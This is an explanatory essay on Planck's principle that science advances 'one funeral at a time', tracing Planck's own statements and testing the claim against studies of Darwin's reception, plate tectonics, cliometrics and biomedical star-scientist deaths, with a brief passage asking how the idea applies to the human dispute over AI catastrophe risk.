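# Planck's Principle: Do Established Scientists Resist New Ideas, and Does the AI Risk Dispute Fit the Pattern?

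## What did Planck claim, and what would make it true?

Planck's principle is the claim that science changes because the opponents of a new idea die and other people take their places, not because the opponents change their minds. It is named after Max Planck (1858–1947), the German physicist whose work on heat radiation in 1900 began quantum theory. Historians, philosophers and sociologists use the label for one extreme account of how scientific opinion changes. In *A Conservative Revolutionary*, a lecture on Planck's outlook, Szegedi describes an opposite extreme, in which scientists give up a theory after the first experiment that refutes it, and names it after the philosopher Karl Popper. Most people know Planck's version as the saying that science advances one funeral at a time, but Planck's own statement was worded differently and was narrower and more hedged.

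### The two passages and the quarrel behind them

Planck made the point at least twice. The better-known version is in *A Scientific Autobiography* (1950), an essay from his last years that appeared in English after his death. He wrote that a new truth prevails without winning over the people who reject it: "its opponents eventually die", and younger people who already know the idea take their place. The German original, which appears in Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*, is less absolute than the English. It uses the verb *pflegt*, "tends to", so Planck was describing a tendency. He also wrote that opponents do not usually declare themselves *belehrt*, meaning corrected or instructed. A scientist could quietly stop arguing and start using the new theory without making such a declaration.

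The other passage comes from a lecture that Planck gave to the Association of German Engineers in Berlin on 17 February 1933, though it is often quoted with the first as if both came from one essay. Planck supplied the date in *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (1949), a German collection of his talks. In the English text, in the collection *The New Science*, he said that an important innovation seldom wins over its opponents gradually: "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul". (Saul persecuted the early Christians until a sudden conversion made him the apostle Paul.) Instead, the opponents die out, and the young learn the idea from the start. Planck argued that if the young carry a new idea forward, then sound planning of school teaching is one of the main conditions of scientific progress.

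Both passages look back on a dispute of the 1880s and 1890s about thermodynamics, the physics of heat. Most physicists of the time thought heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one was like a weight falling. Planck thought the comparison was wrong. A fallen weight can in principle rise again and leave everything else unchanged, as the bob of a frictionless pendulum would, but nothing can undo the flow of heat so completely. Planck called any process that can't be undone in this way "irreversible". He used entropy, a quantity defined by the physicist Rudolf Clausius, to mark the direction of such processes, because total entropy grows in every natural process. A rival school called Energetics, in which the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald was prominent, based its own second law of thermodynamics on the analogy with the weight. Its members considered irreversibility inessential. They even disputed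 that temperature has an absolute zero, arguing that only differences in temperature can be measured, as with height.

Planck had what he regarded as a conclusive theoretical proof, but he recalled in his autobiography that nobody could get a hearing against the authority of Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach. The neglect had started with his 1879 doctoral dissertation. Gustav Kirchhoff, one of his teachers in Berlin, disapproved of its argument, Hermann von Helmholtz probably never read it, and Clausius did not answer his letters.

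The end of the dispute fits Planck's famous sentence rather badly. Ludwig Boltzmann, who worked from the theory that matter consists of atoms, treated the growth of entropy as a matter of probability. Molecules mix, like two powders in a shaken vessel, and practically never separate again. In the 1933 lecture Planck credited the rapid success of atomism to experiments near the end of the nineteenth century. In the autobiography he called his own contribution to the victory superfluous. He did not say how many opponents changed their minds or how many died unconvinced. The camps also did not divide by generation, since Boltzmann (born in 1844) was older than Helm (1851) and Ostwald (1853). Ostwald accepted atoms by 1909.

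Planck's story includes at least two opponents who converted, one of them Planck himself, although he told it to show that opponents do not convert. By his own account he was at first "even hostile" to the atomic theory, because he believed that the growth of entropy had no exceptions, while Boltzmann allowed for occasional ones. He approved the publication of his pupil Ernst Zermelo's attack on Boltzmann's proof. But in 1900 he used Boltzmann's statistical method because he needed it to derive his own radiation law. *Planck, Photon Statistics, and Bose-Einstein Condensation* (Greenberger, Erez and colleagues, 2007) quotes a later letter in which he called the switch "an act of desperation".

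His later record is mixed. Albert Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905. Planck, then 47, gave a talk on it on 23 March 1906, as Hoffmann notes in *Kollegen im Widerstreit*. The physicist James Franck, in his introduction to *The New Science*, counted Planck among the very first advocates of Einstein's ideas. But Einstein also proposed in 1905 that light consists of separate packets of energy, or light quanta, and Planck rejected this. Klein (1966), a historian of quantum theory, presents him as unable to accept so extreme a position. When Planck recommended Einstein for the Prussian Academy of Sciences, he asked the members not to hold the light quantum too much against Einstein, who had merely "overshot the target", in the wording Szegedi quotes. Greenberger and colleagues argue that as late as 1913, Planck did not believe that the energy levels of either radiation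 or the oscillators emitting it were discrete.

Planck was in his late forties and early fifties when he welcomed Einstein's theory of relativity but resisted his proposal of light quanta. Age can hardly explain the difference. It is better explained by how well each idea fit what Planck already valued. He had spent his career looking for absolutes in nature, and relativity offered him one in the velocity of light, while light quanta threatened the classical physics he wanted to keep. In 1913 he said he would stay within classical dynamics until the experimental facts left no other course. Some readers will call that caution and others entrenchment, which means holding a position more firmly than the evidence warrants because of past investment in it. The date he gave way cannot settle which it was, because that depends on how good the evidence for light quanta was in 1913 and what else could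 have explained that evidence.

In *Adage*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2017) traced the wording about funerals to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and credited Planck. The 1976 edition of Samuelson's textbook *Economics* has the phrase "funeral by funeral, science progressed" in a passage on how Keynes's ideas took hold. Just before the phrase, Samuelson refers to Thomas Kuhn, the historian who treated stubborn resistance as a normal part of science. O'Toole found no such line in the 1970 edition.

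The idea also took on a new meaning in the new wording. In an article for *The Economist*, *In death, there is life*, Spinney (2016) credited the saying to Planck and took him to mean that the death of a dominant figure frees people with other views to make their case, and perhaps shifts funding. This point about power is missing from Planck's famous sentence, though not from his complaint about Ostwald, Helm and Mach.

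### Four claims that can come apart

Someone who repeats the slogan may have any of four things in mind.

The most familiar version of the claim is that older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones do. To test it, a historian needs birth years and dates of acceptance for everyone who worked in the field when the theory appeared. The list has to include those who died without accepting the theory, because they are likely to be old and are the people the slogan is about. The historian must also decide what counts as acceptance (a published endorsement, a private letter, use of the theory in one's own work), because the choice can move a date by years. The gap between older and younger scientists also has to be large enough to matter, and in several historical cases researchers have found that age made little difference.

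The claim that opponents rarely convert covers fewer people and does not depend on age, so a thirty-year-old opponent who never converts supports it as much as a seventy-year-old does. Testing it requires a list of people who argued against the theory, leaving out undecided colleagues, and a record of what each of them did afterwards. Ideally, the list would be compiled before anyone knew how the argument would end. If 60 of 80 opponents convert within ten years, the claim is false, even if the oldest convert last.

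A third reading is that a field's opinion changes mainly by replacement, as some people leave and others enter, and only a little by conversion, as members change their minds. Testing this requires the views of the same people at two dates, along with the views of those who left or arrived in between. If pollsters can't tell which respondents answered both of two polls taken ten years apart, a rise in support from 20 to 69 per cent might be all conversion or mostly replacement.

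The final claim, about power, is that the presence of eminent people keeps others out. This could be true even in a field where nobody ever changes their mind, since the people who stay away may never have taken part in the argument. To test it, researchers can look at who publishes, gets funded and gets cited in a subfield before and after the death of a star scientist (a researcher in the top few per cent by funding, citations or honours), and compare that subfield with similar ones whose stars are still alive. Death makes a better test than retirement, because a star may retire just when the subfield has begun to move on. Even a clear result would not show why newcomers had stayed away. They may have been obstructed, or they may have preferred not to compete with someone so good.

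These readings have different practical implications. If ageing makes scientists resist new ideas, a field with many old members has a problem whatever they learned as students. If gatekeeping holds new ideas back, changing how funders and journals choose their referees might help, even if scientists' ages and opinions stayed the same.

### Age, cohort and period

Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that physicists aged 30 are more willing than physicists aged 70 to accept some theory. This may be an age effect, caused by how old people are or how long their careers have lasted. It may equally be a cohort effect, caused by when people were born or trained. The older group learned from other teachers and textbooks, and might have answered the same way at 30 as they do at 70. If answers have changed in a second survey ten years later, the cause may also be a period effect, a change that reaches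 people of every age at once, such as one caused by a decisive experiment.

Planck wrote about cohorts, describing a generation that meets the idea at the beginning of its education. The popular picture is instead that people's minds become less flexible as they age. A single survey cannot separate the effects of age and cohort, and more surveys help less than one might hope.

The obstacle is arithmetical. The calendar year equals a person's birth year plus that person's age, so anyone who knows two of the three knows the third. Write A for age, C for birth year and P for calendar year, and suppose that the level of acceptance, in percentage points and up to a constant, is

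aA + cC + pP, where P = A + C.

Adding any number k to both a and c and subtracting it from p leaves the total unchanged, because kA + kC − k(A + C) is zero. Infinitely many combinations of age, cohort and period effects therefore fit the data equally well.

Two imaginary fields illustrate this. In the first, each year of ageing lowers a scientist's acceptance by one point, while each calendar year brings new evidence that raises everyone's by one point. In the second, ageing and evidence have no effect, but scientists born in any given year are one point more accepting than those born the year before. Surveys of the two fields would give the same figures for every age in every year. Following individuals through their careers would not distinguish the fields either, because each person's acceptance stays constant for life in both, in the first because new evidence offsets ageing and in the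 second because neither has any effect.

Researchers can separate these effects only by adding an assumption or further evidence. They may assume that one of the effects is zero and defend that assumption. They may look for people whose age and training do not match, such as a physicist who earned her doctorate at 45 and so learned from the same textbooks as colleagues of 28. Or they may look for sudden jumps, which can be identified even though steady trends cannot be separated. If opinion shifts at every age in the year of a particular experiment, a period effect is by far the best explanation.

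### Counting conversion and replacement

The split between conversion and replacement is easier to compute, if the records exist. Suppose 20 of the 100 scientists in a field accept a new theory. Over some years, 30 scientists leave, including 3 who accept the theory, and 30 others enter, including 27 who accept it. Among the 70 who stay, the number who accept it rises from 17 to 42.

| Group | Scientists | Accepters at the start | Accepters at the end |
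|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 70 | 17 | 42 |
| Left | 30 | 3 | – |
| Entered | 30 | – | 27 |
| Whole field | 100 at each date | 20 | 69 |

Acceptance has risen by 49 points, 25 from conversion (42 − 17) and 24 from replacement (27 − 3). Replacement alone would have brought acceptance to 44 per cent and conversion alone to 45, so neither would have given the theory a majority.

Of the 80 who did not accept the theory at the start, 25 came to accept it, 27 left the field, and 28 are still in the field and unpersuaded, assuming that nobody who accepted the theory later gave it up. A supporter of Planck's claim could cite the 55 who are not recorded as converts, and a critic could cite the 25 who are. Both would be describing this field correctly, which is a good reason to ask for the numbers before arguing over the claim.

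The longer the interval between the two counts, the more the result understates conversion. A scientist who rejects a theory in 1900, accepts it in 1905 and dies in 1920 is recorded as a convert if the counts are taken in 1900 and 1910. If they are taken in 1900 and 1925, she is recorded as a non-accepter who died. Over sixty years, nearly everyone in the first count will have gone, so nearly all change looks like replacement, regardless of how many scientists changed their minds.

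Replacement does not require deaths, either, because people also leave a field for other work, and a field can grow. If the original 100 all stay and keep their opinions, and 90 of 100 newcomers accept the theory, acceptance rises from 20 per cent to 55 (110 out of 200). If the newcomers learned the theory from converts, part of the change that the table assigns to replacement also depended on conversion.

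### The dispute over AI catastrophe

Planck wrote about theories that had already won, but the dispute over AI catastrophe risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or harm of comparable scale, has no agreed winner. Sceptics think the risk is very small or remote, while the concerned think it is large enough to demand action now. Both camps contain eminent people with long public records, and either can cast the other as the old guard. A sceptic may be clinging to an outdated picture of what machines can do, and someone who has warned of disaster for twenty years has staked a reputation on the warning. Historians can ask how long an opponent of atoms took to admit he was wrong, but nobody can yet say which side is wrong about AI risk. The usable evidence is therefore whether people on each side changed their views when the facts went against what they had said, and whether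 opinion among AI researchers has shifted because people changed their minds or because new people arrived.

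## Were older scientists slower to accept the theories that won?

The claim about age is the easiest of the four to check against historical records, because biographies give birth years and old journals show who argued for what. Researchers have checked it for theories in chemistry, biology, economic history and geology. Where older scientists were slower, age explained only a small part of the variation in who accepted the theory. In geology, the first people to accept the new theory were unusually senior.

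### Evolution in Britain

In 1978 the philosopher David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, published *Planck's Principle*, which tested the principle against the reception of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). They compared the ages of British scientists in 1859 with when each accepted evolution. The great majority had accepted it by 1869, and the minority who had not were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had. Among those who had accepted it by then, older scientists did so as early as younger ones.

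Some later writers have cited this result as confirmation of Planck's principle, and others as a failure to confirm it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a study of what happens to a subfield after a leading scientist dies, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) list it among tests that gave the age claim little support.

The disagreement is partly about which number to look at. Hold-outs can be ten years older on average than scientists who accept a theory, even though age explains little of the difference in who accepts it. The share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation between age and acceptance, measures how well age predicts who accepts. It is zero if age is no help and 100 per cent if age predicts acceptance perfectly. Suppose a fifth of a sample holds out, the hold-outs are ten years older on average, and ages within each group have a standard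 deviation of 12 years. The variance in age between the groups is 0.2 × 0.8 × 10² = 16, the variance within them is 12² = 144, and the share is 16 / 160, or 10 per cent. If only a tenth of the sample holds out, the share falls to about 6 per cent.

Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker reanalysed the case in *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995). Azoulay and colleagues count their result, too, as giving the age claim little support. Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, cites the reanalysis as finding that age had no influence on acceptance across the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869. That would remove even the weak support in Hull's original study. But with 78 people, chance alone can push a correlation up or down by about 0.22, so a real age effect worth 4 per cent of the variance, a correlation of 0.2, could easily be missed.

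Deaths make it harder to compare older and younger scientists. Suppose both groups are equally open to a new theory, and a tenth of those still unconvinced in each group accept it every year. After ten years, 65 per cent of the younger group will have accepted it. If the older scientists also have a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, only about 55 per cent of them will have accepted it in that time. A historian who counted the dead as rejecters would find that older scientists were slower, when they only had less time. Excluding the dead would also distort the comparison, because it would remove many of the oldest opponents. It is better to calculate, for each year, the proportion of living, unconvinced scientists who accepted the theory. That requires a date for every conversion, and many scientists never published one.

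### Cliometrics and the cost of retraining

Diamond asked the same question about his own discipline in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980). Cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history, had divided economic historians. Diamond drew his sample from the 1977 directory of the Economic History Association, stopping arbitrarily at the 117th person, and classed each person as a cliometrician or not. He used a logit regression, a method for outcomes with only two possible values, to see how well year of birth predicted which group they belonged to. Birth year had a statistically significant effect, but it explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in acceptance.

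Economists had a reason to expect age to matter more. Learning a new technique takes time now and brings benefits later, so it is worth less to someone with a short career ahead. Suppose a historian loses two years of output by retraining and produces a tenth more from then on. She comes out ahead only if she has more than twenty years left to work. A historian of 35 would gain from retraining and one of 58 would not, even if they agreed about the technique's merits. So older scholars can have a sensible reason, unrelated to stubbornness, for adopting a technique late. This reason should have mattered a lot for a technique as demanding as econometrics, so it is a little surprising that age explained so little.

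The effect may look weak partly because Diamond recorded what people did, and a historian of medieval law can admire cliometrics without using it. The directory also listed only people who were still members in 1977, so it left out economic historians who had opposed the method and had since died or left. Many of them would have been among the oldest. Because Diamond had data from only one date, he could not separate the effect of being old from the effect of having trained before the method existed.

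Diamond had earlier tried to test the principle using marginal utility, the theory that a good's value depends on the satisfaction from one more unit of it. He started from George Stigler's list of economists who accepted the theory. The sample was small, and it was hard to determine when each economist had accepted the theory. Worse, everyone on the list had been between 4 and 34 years old when the theory appeared in 1871, so the test included no older economists. The list also left out anyone who never accepted the theory. Diamond considered the test of questionable value. He also mentioned an unpublished paper by David Levy, on the theory that wage demands drive inflation, which reported results against Planck's principle.

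### The first geologists to move

For most of the first half of the twentieth century, geologists believed that the continents stay where they are. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued that they drift. Geologists fiercely attacked the idea in the 1920s, and it had few followers in the 1940s. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, this began to change in the 1950s, when more sensitive magnetometers let researchers determine from ancient rocks the direction of the earth's magnetic field at the time the rocks formed. In 1966 and 1967, the combined findings about the ocean floor, rock magnetism and earthquakes persuaded many geologists that the crust moves. They adopted the theory of plate tectonics, which holds that the earth's outer shell consists of large plates that move slowly over the mantle.

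The physicist James Trefil says the whole switch to plate tectonics took less than five years. That is too fast for deaths to explain. If a scientific career lasts 35 years and a field keeps a steady size, about one scientist in seven is replaced over five years. Even if everyone who left had opposed plate tectonics and every newcomer had supported it, support would have risen by only about 14 percentage points. Unless the field was growing very fast, most of the change must have come from scientists changing their minds.

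In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), Peter Messeri studied which scientists were first to accept that the earth's crust moves. He examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who were active in relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s. He dated acceptance to the year a scientist took up research that assumed a moving crust, and he measured age by career length. He also accounted for differences in eminence and research interests, which tend to vary with age.

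The pattern reversed as the debate went on. Up to 1963, the few scientists who had adopted the new view were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap was 23 years in 1964 and narrowed once opinion began to shift in 1966. The adopters then became the younger group.

Messeri's explanation is that holding a new theory is risky while most colleagues think it absurd, and scientists with established careers can take that risk more safely. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, also attribute the result to job security. On this account, the risk disappears once the theory becomes respectable, and whatever makes younger scientists more open to new ideas can then take effect.

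A little arithmetic makes the mechanism clearer. Let p be the chance, in a scientist's own estimate, that the theory will turn out right, G what she gains by backing it early if it does, and L what she loses if it does not. Backing it is worthwhile if pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose G is 3 for everyone. For a tenured professor with many honours, L may be only 1, so she should publish once p passes 25 per cent. For a junior researcher who could lose his next post, L may be 9, so he should wait until p passes 75 per cent. If the evidence raises everyone's estimate of p from 20 to 90 per cent over a few years, the professor will publish before the junior researcher, even though their estimates were always the same.

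Messeri may have dated when geologists were willing to support the theory publicly, rather than when they came to believe it. A researcher of 30 who believed in moving continents in 1963 but kept quiet counts as a non-adopter. Editors and grant committees may also have been more patient with a speculative paper from a famous name, so some younger believers may have tried to speak up and failed. Either way, the data count against the idea that older scientists cannot accept new ideas, but they do not show that older geologists believed this one sooner. Adopters were also rare before 1966, so a handful of distinguished enthusiasts could produce a gap of twenty years.

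Chemists showed a pattern similar to the geologists' in the late eighteenth century, when Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory of burning displaced an older theory based on a substance called phlogiston. H. Gilman McCann, in *Chemistry Transformed* (1978), examined papers published between 1760 and 1795 and found that older authors used the oxygen theory less. Yet the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists became more likely than older ones to adopt the theory only after 1785, when chemists were converting in large numbers. Friendship with Lavoisier may explain the early conversions better than tenure does, so the case supports Messeri's claim about timing more than his explanation for it.

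McCann also found that French scientists were getting younger on average during the period and British scientists older. He argued that the ageing of the British community slowed acceptance among British scientists of every age. If he was right, the usual test, which compares younger and older scientists, can miss the effect of colleagues' ages. A historian who compared young and old chemists within Britain would find both groups slow and might conclude that age didn't matter. McCann's comparison is weak evidence, though, because it covers only two countries, and they differed in many other ways at the time.

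Age is also correlated with other possible causes of resistance. In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), Bernard Barber suggested that the real causes might be things scientists accumulate over a career: publications that depend on the old theory, high standing, offices in learned societies, and membership of a school of thought. John Stewart, whose work on the reception of continental drift includes *Drifting Continents and Colliding Paradigms* (1990), therefore compared age with publication record and investment in the old view as possible explanations for geologists' resistance.

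A comparison by age alone could mislead if older scientists have also published more on the old theory. Suppose that 30 per cent of geologists with many papers on fixed continents accept the new theory, and 70 per cent of all others do, whatever their age. If three-quarters of the older geologists and a quarter of the younger ones have many such papers, then 40 per cent of the older group and 60 per cent of the younger accept the theory. Age would appear to explain the 20-point gap even though it has no effect. Investment in the old theory is also closer than age to what entrenchment means. But even a clear effect of investment would be ambiguous, because someone who has written thirty papers within the old theory has a stake in it and also knows more than most people about the observations that the new theory has yet to explain.

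### Opponents who converted

These studies cover whole fields, in which most people had never taken sides in print, whereas Planck wrote about opponents. Gorham's *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991) examines one such opponent, the English mathematical physicist James Jeans (1877–1946). Jeans spent years defending a classical account of heat radiation against Planck's quantum theory, but in 1914 he published a report for the Physical Society of London that made the case for quanta. He was still in his thirties, so his conversion is evidence about whether opponents change their minds, not about the effect of age.

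Hull gives another example in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan began his fruit fly experiments to support certain beliefs about heredity, but eventually gave up nearly all of them. He described no moment of conversion. His results forced him to change one belief after another, which he did reluctantly. If scientists usually change their minds this way, Planck was looking for the wrong thing when he remarked that Saul rarely becomes Paul, and a historian who dates a conversion to a single year is simplifying a process that may have taken ten years.

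Hull points out that a single counterexample can in principle refute a universal claim, while no number of favourable examples can confirm one. But scholars seldom make universal claims about science, and Planck wrote only of what tends to happen. Hull argues that testing a tendency requires counting people, preferably a lot of them.

John Blackmore asked *Is Planck's 'Principle' True?* in a three-page note in 1978. The answer depends heavily on who counts as an opponent of a theory, so that has to be settled before any counting can start. If the word covers only people who never accept the theory, the principle is true by definition, because they will certainly die without accepting it. If it covers everyone who argued against the theory at the start, the principle can be false, and Jeans is evidence against it.

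The age of the last resisters is also weak evidence for Planck's principle, because anyone who holds out for decades grows old. The usual examples are Joseph Priestley, who never accepted the oxygen theory, Louis Agassiz, who never accepted evolution, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who never accepted continental drift. All three lived to be old. But a naturalist who rejected Darwin at 35 in 1859 and never relented was 75 by 1899, and would by then look like a typical elderly diehard. Lifelong resisters also don't necessarily delay anyone else. British scientists mostly accepted evolution within ten years, while Agassiz, in America, went on objecting.

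It is just as unclear what should count as being convinced. In *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in the geological revolution, recalls that he and his colleagues adopted plate tectonics pragmatically, because it accounted efficiently for their measurements and predicted results they could check. He would not say that their first motive was to search for truth as such. By that standard, a scientist accepts a theory when he starts to work with it. Messeri's dates fit this meaning well, but the dates for the Darwin study fit a different one because they rest on written opinions.

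Hull accepts rough measures of this kind because scientists use them all the time. For example, biologists proposed comparing the numbers of predators and prey among fossils to find out whether dinosaurs were warm-blooded. Prey outnumber living warm-blooded predators by about 50 to 1 and cold-blooded ones by about 5 to 1, so even a very patchy fossil record might settle the question. The argument works because the difference is tenfold. Errors in the dates of acceptance would not hide an age effect that large, and the studies do rule out the strong claim that age largely decides who accepts a new theory. But errors could hide a small effect or make a moderate one look small. If half the variation in recorded dates is noise and age explains 16 per cent of the variation in the true dates, it will appear to explain only 8 per cent.

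### The theories that lost

In all the main cases, from oxygen to plate tectonics, the new idea won. Choosing only such cases makes resistance look worse than it may have been. *Cold Fusion, Polywater & N-Rays* (Kim, 2019) describes a lecture by the chemist Dan Shechtman about three claimed discoveries that became popular and were then discredited: N-rays (a new form of radiation), polywater (a new form of water), and cold fusion (a way to fuse atomic nuclei at room temperature). Denis Rousseau's *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992) blames a loss of objectivity for the false conclusions about polywater. Chemists who refused to believe in polywater were right, but no study of how scientists received Darwin or plate tectonics includes this kind of correct resistance.

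The size of the distortion depends on how often new ideas are correct. Suppose that scientists who hear of a new and surprising claim accept a share a of such claims, whether or not they are true, and that a share q of the claims are true. Their judgements are then correct in a proportion

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

of cases. Let younger scientists accept 60 per cent and older ones 40 per cent, and let one claim in five be true. Someone who looks only at the true claims will find that the young accepted 60 per cent of them and the old 40, and will conclude that the old are a drag on progress. Over all the claims, however, the young are right 44 per cent of the time and the old 56. Readier acceptance improves the score only if more than half of all surprising claims are true. The sum treats the two kinds of error as equally costly, which they may not be: a year wasted on polywater is a smaller loss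 than a generation without plate tectonics. It also assumes that neither group can tell good claims from bad, and if older scientists rejected polywater and accepted plate tectonics, the quality of their judgement would matter more than their speed.

Studying only winning theories also has the opposite effect, because it leaves out any good idea that older opponents permanently suppressed. The most damaging resistance therefore goes unrecorded. This selection may make the people who resisted look worse than they were, and the institutions that let them resist look better. Azoulay and colleagues add that revolutions are a special case, because they are rare and a working scientist who ignores a revolutionary theory is at a serious disadvantage. In ordinary research, where no single result is so overwhelming, established scientists may have more room to hold others back.

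Even for a theory that won, whether scientists seem slow to accept it can depend on the date from which the delay is measured. Geologists changed their minds within a few years of the evidence of the mid-1960s, but about forty years after the debate over Wegener in the 1920s. A man who dismissed drift in 1925 at the age of 45 would have been 86 by the time the field accepted it. Measuring from the 1960s is fairer to the critics. As Trefil notes, Wegener had no mechanism that could move a continent, and parts of his theory were false, so those who rejected it in 1925 were not rejecting plate tectonics. But someone who thinks the fit between the continents already deserved more attention in 1925 will see a generation of opponents who died before they could be shown wrong, much as Planck described. Messeri's sample can't be used to test that view, because it contains only people who were still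 working in the 1960s.

Comparing old and young members of a field also can't measure how much newcomers change it. Sobchuk and Beheim think tests of Planck's principle seem to conflict partly because some researchers study the people who arrive, others study the people who leave, and few study both. They measured the two effects separately in 23,162 works of English-language fiction published between 1850 and 1940 by 6,177 authors. Turnover among authors changed what novels were about more than authors switching topics did, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. These proportions may not hold for geologists, because novelists have no experiments to settle their disagreements. But students whose first textbook in 1975 taught plate tectonics had no earlier theory to give up, and in Planck's account, students like these made a new theory secure.

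## What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies?

Historical records help little in testing the claim about power. Historians can find out what Agassiz thought of evolution, but they cannot read papers that other naturalists may have chosen not to write because of him. Economists have instead studied what changes after an eminent scientist dies.

In the largest study of this kind, published in 2019, Azoulay and colleagues examined biomedical research in the United States. After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published much less in the subfield, and scientists who had never worked with the star published somewhat more.

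### Subfields with and without a death

Azoulay and colleagues started with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession. Each had large grants, many citations, many patents, membership of a national academy or an award for promising younger researchers. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61. About half died after a long illness and about two-fifths suddenly. On average they had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

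The researchers next had to define each star's subfields. They grouped papers by text rather than by citations or co-authorship, because they wanted to see how those two changed after a death. PubMed, the main database of medical papers, has an algorithm that finds related papers by comparing titles, abstracts and the subject keywords that professional indexers assign. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, the researchers treated the related papers as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had led 12 such papers, so he contributed 12 subfields. One was based on a 1998 article in *Science* on how budding yeast forms spores, for which the algorithm found 72 related papers.

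The 452 stars yielded 3,076 subfields. Each subfield had an average of about 76 papers by the year of the star's death, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no papers. A "field" here is closer to a research problem than to a discipline such as genetics.

Subfields also grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to anyone's death, so the researchers needed a comparison for each one. They looked for papers in the same journal and year as the dead star's paper, led by a living star of similar age, with a similar number of authors and citations. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was an article on the hepatitis C virus by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. Papers related to these matches formed 31,142 control subfields. The researchers assigned each control the year in which the matching dead star died, so that it also had a "before" and an "after".

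The comparison is called difference-in-differences. Suppose scientists who never worked with the star publish 10 papers a year in a subfield before the death and 9 a year afterwards, while output in the matched subfields falls from 10 to 8. The star's subfield has kept 90 per cent of its output and the matched subfields 80 per cent. Since 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, the estimated effect of the death is a 12.5 per cent rise, even though the number of papers fell.

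The statistical model does the same with thousands of subfields at once:

expected papers = exp(b₁ × After + b₂ × After × Died + terms for the subfield, its age and the calendar year).

"After" equals 1 in the years following the death, or following the assigned date in a control subfield. "Died" equals 1 only in subfields where a star died. After the death or assigned date, output changes by a factor of exp(b₁) in the control subfields and exp(b₁ + b₂) in the subfields that lost a star. The ratio of these factors is exp(b₂), so the effect of the death in per cent is 100 × (exp(b₂) − 1).

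The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same path had nobody died. They followed similar paths up to the death, which is encouraging because the matching did not use the number of papers in a subfield. Expected deaths are a bigger concern, because a star who knows that death is near can arrange a succession. When the researchers analysed sudden and expected deaths separately, the main results held for both, though the estimates were less precise.

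### Fewer papers from collaborators, more from others

Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the control subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The total rose by about 5 per cent, which is too small to distinguish statistically from no change. The number of NIH awards supporting collaborators' papers also fell, by about 23 per cent, while the number supporting other people's papers rose by about 12 per cent.

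Both effects grew over time, and neither showed any sign of fading five years after a death. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) gives the two main figures as yearly rates, but they are average differences over the whole period after a death. If the 8.6 per cent figure were a yearly rate, output would more than double within ten years.

In the raw figures, activity in both groups of subfields peaked about two years before the death and then declined. This is probably because the researchers built each subfield around a paper published not long before the death, when interest in its topic was likely to be high. The "rise" in papers by non-collaborators is therefore mostly a slower decline than in the controls, as in the example with 9 papers and 8.

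Total output rises slightly, even though collaborators publish 21 per cent less and others 8.6 per cent more, because collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers. In a subfield of 76 papers, they would account for 8.5 and others for about 68, so the collaborators would publish 1.8 fewer papers and the others 5.8 more. Azoulay and colleagues describe the collaborators' losses as largely offsetting the newcomers' gains, but on these shares they would offset only about a third. The counts also leave out the star's own papers, so a subfield that loses a prolific author could publish less in all even though everyone else together publishes more.

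### Why collaborators published less

Two of the three researchers had already found that collaborators' output drops after a star dies. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; final version 2010) followed 5,267 scientists who had written papers with one of 112 stars who died suddenly. The researchers weighted each paper by how often articles in its journal were cited. The co-authors' weighted output fell by about 8 per cent compared with that of similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive, or by about 5 per cent excluding papers written with the star. The decline became clear after three or four years, and output did not recover.

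Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang concluded that when a star died, collaborators mainly lost a source of ideas. Collaborators suffered more if they worked on topics close to the star's, and there was weaker evidence that they suffered more if the star's work had been highly cited. If the main loss had been the star's influence in steering grants and introductions towards them, those who had relied on a well-connected star should have suffered most. But co-authors of stars with links to NIH grant panels did not suffer significantly more than others. Neither did the stars' former trainees, or co-authors of stars who connected many other scientists. The researchers could not rule out every form of influence, such as a word with a journal editor.

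*Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network*, a separate analysis of the sudden deaths of star scientists, fits this conclusion. It found that collaborators' co-author networks developed the same way whether or not the star had died. Most scientific collaborations are short, so collaborators were used to finding new partners, but they seem to have been unable to replace what the star contributed to their thinking.

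The two star-death studies also suggest that some collaborators changed topic. Collaborators' output fell by 8 per cent across all subjects in the earlier study, but by 21 per cent within the star's subfields in the later one. The studies used different samples and measures, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but such a large gap is hard to explain if everyone who stopped publishing in the subfield stopped publishing altogether.

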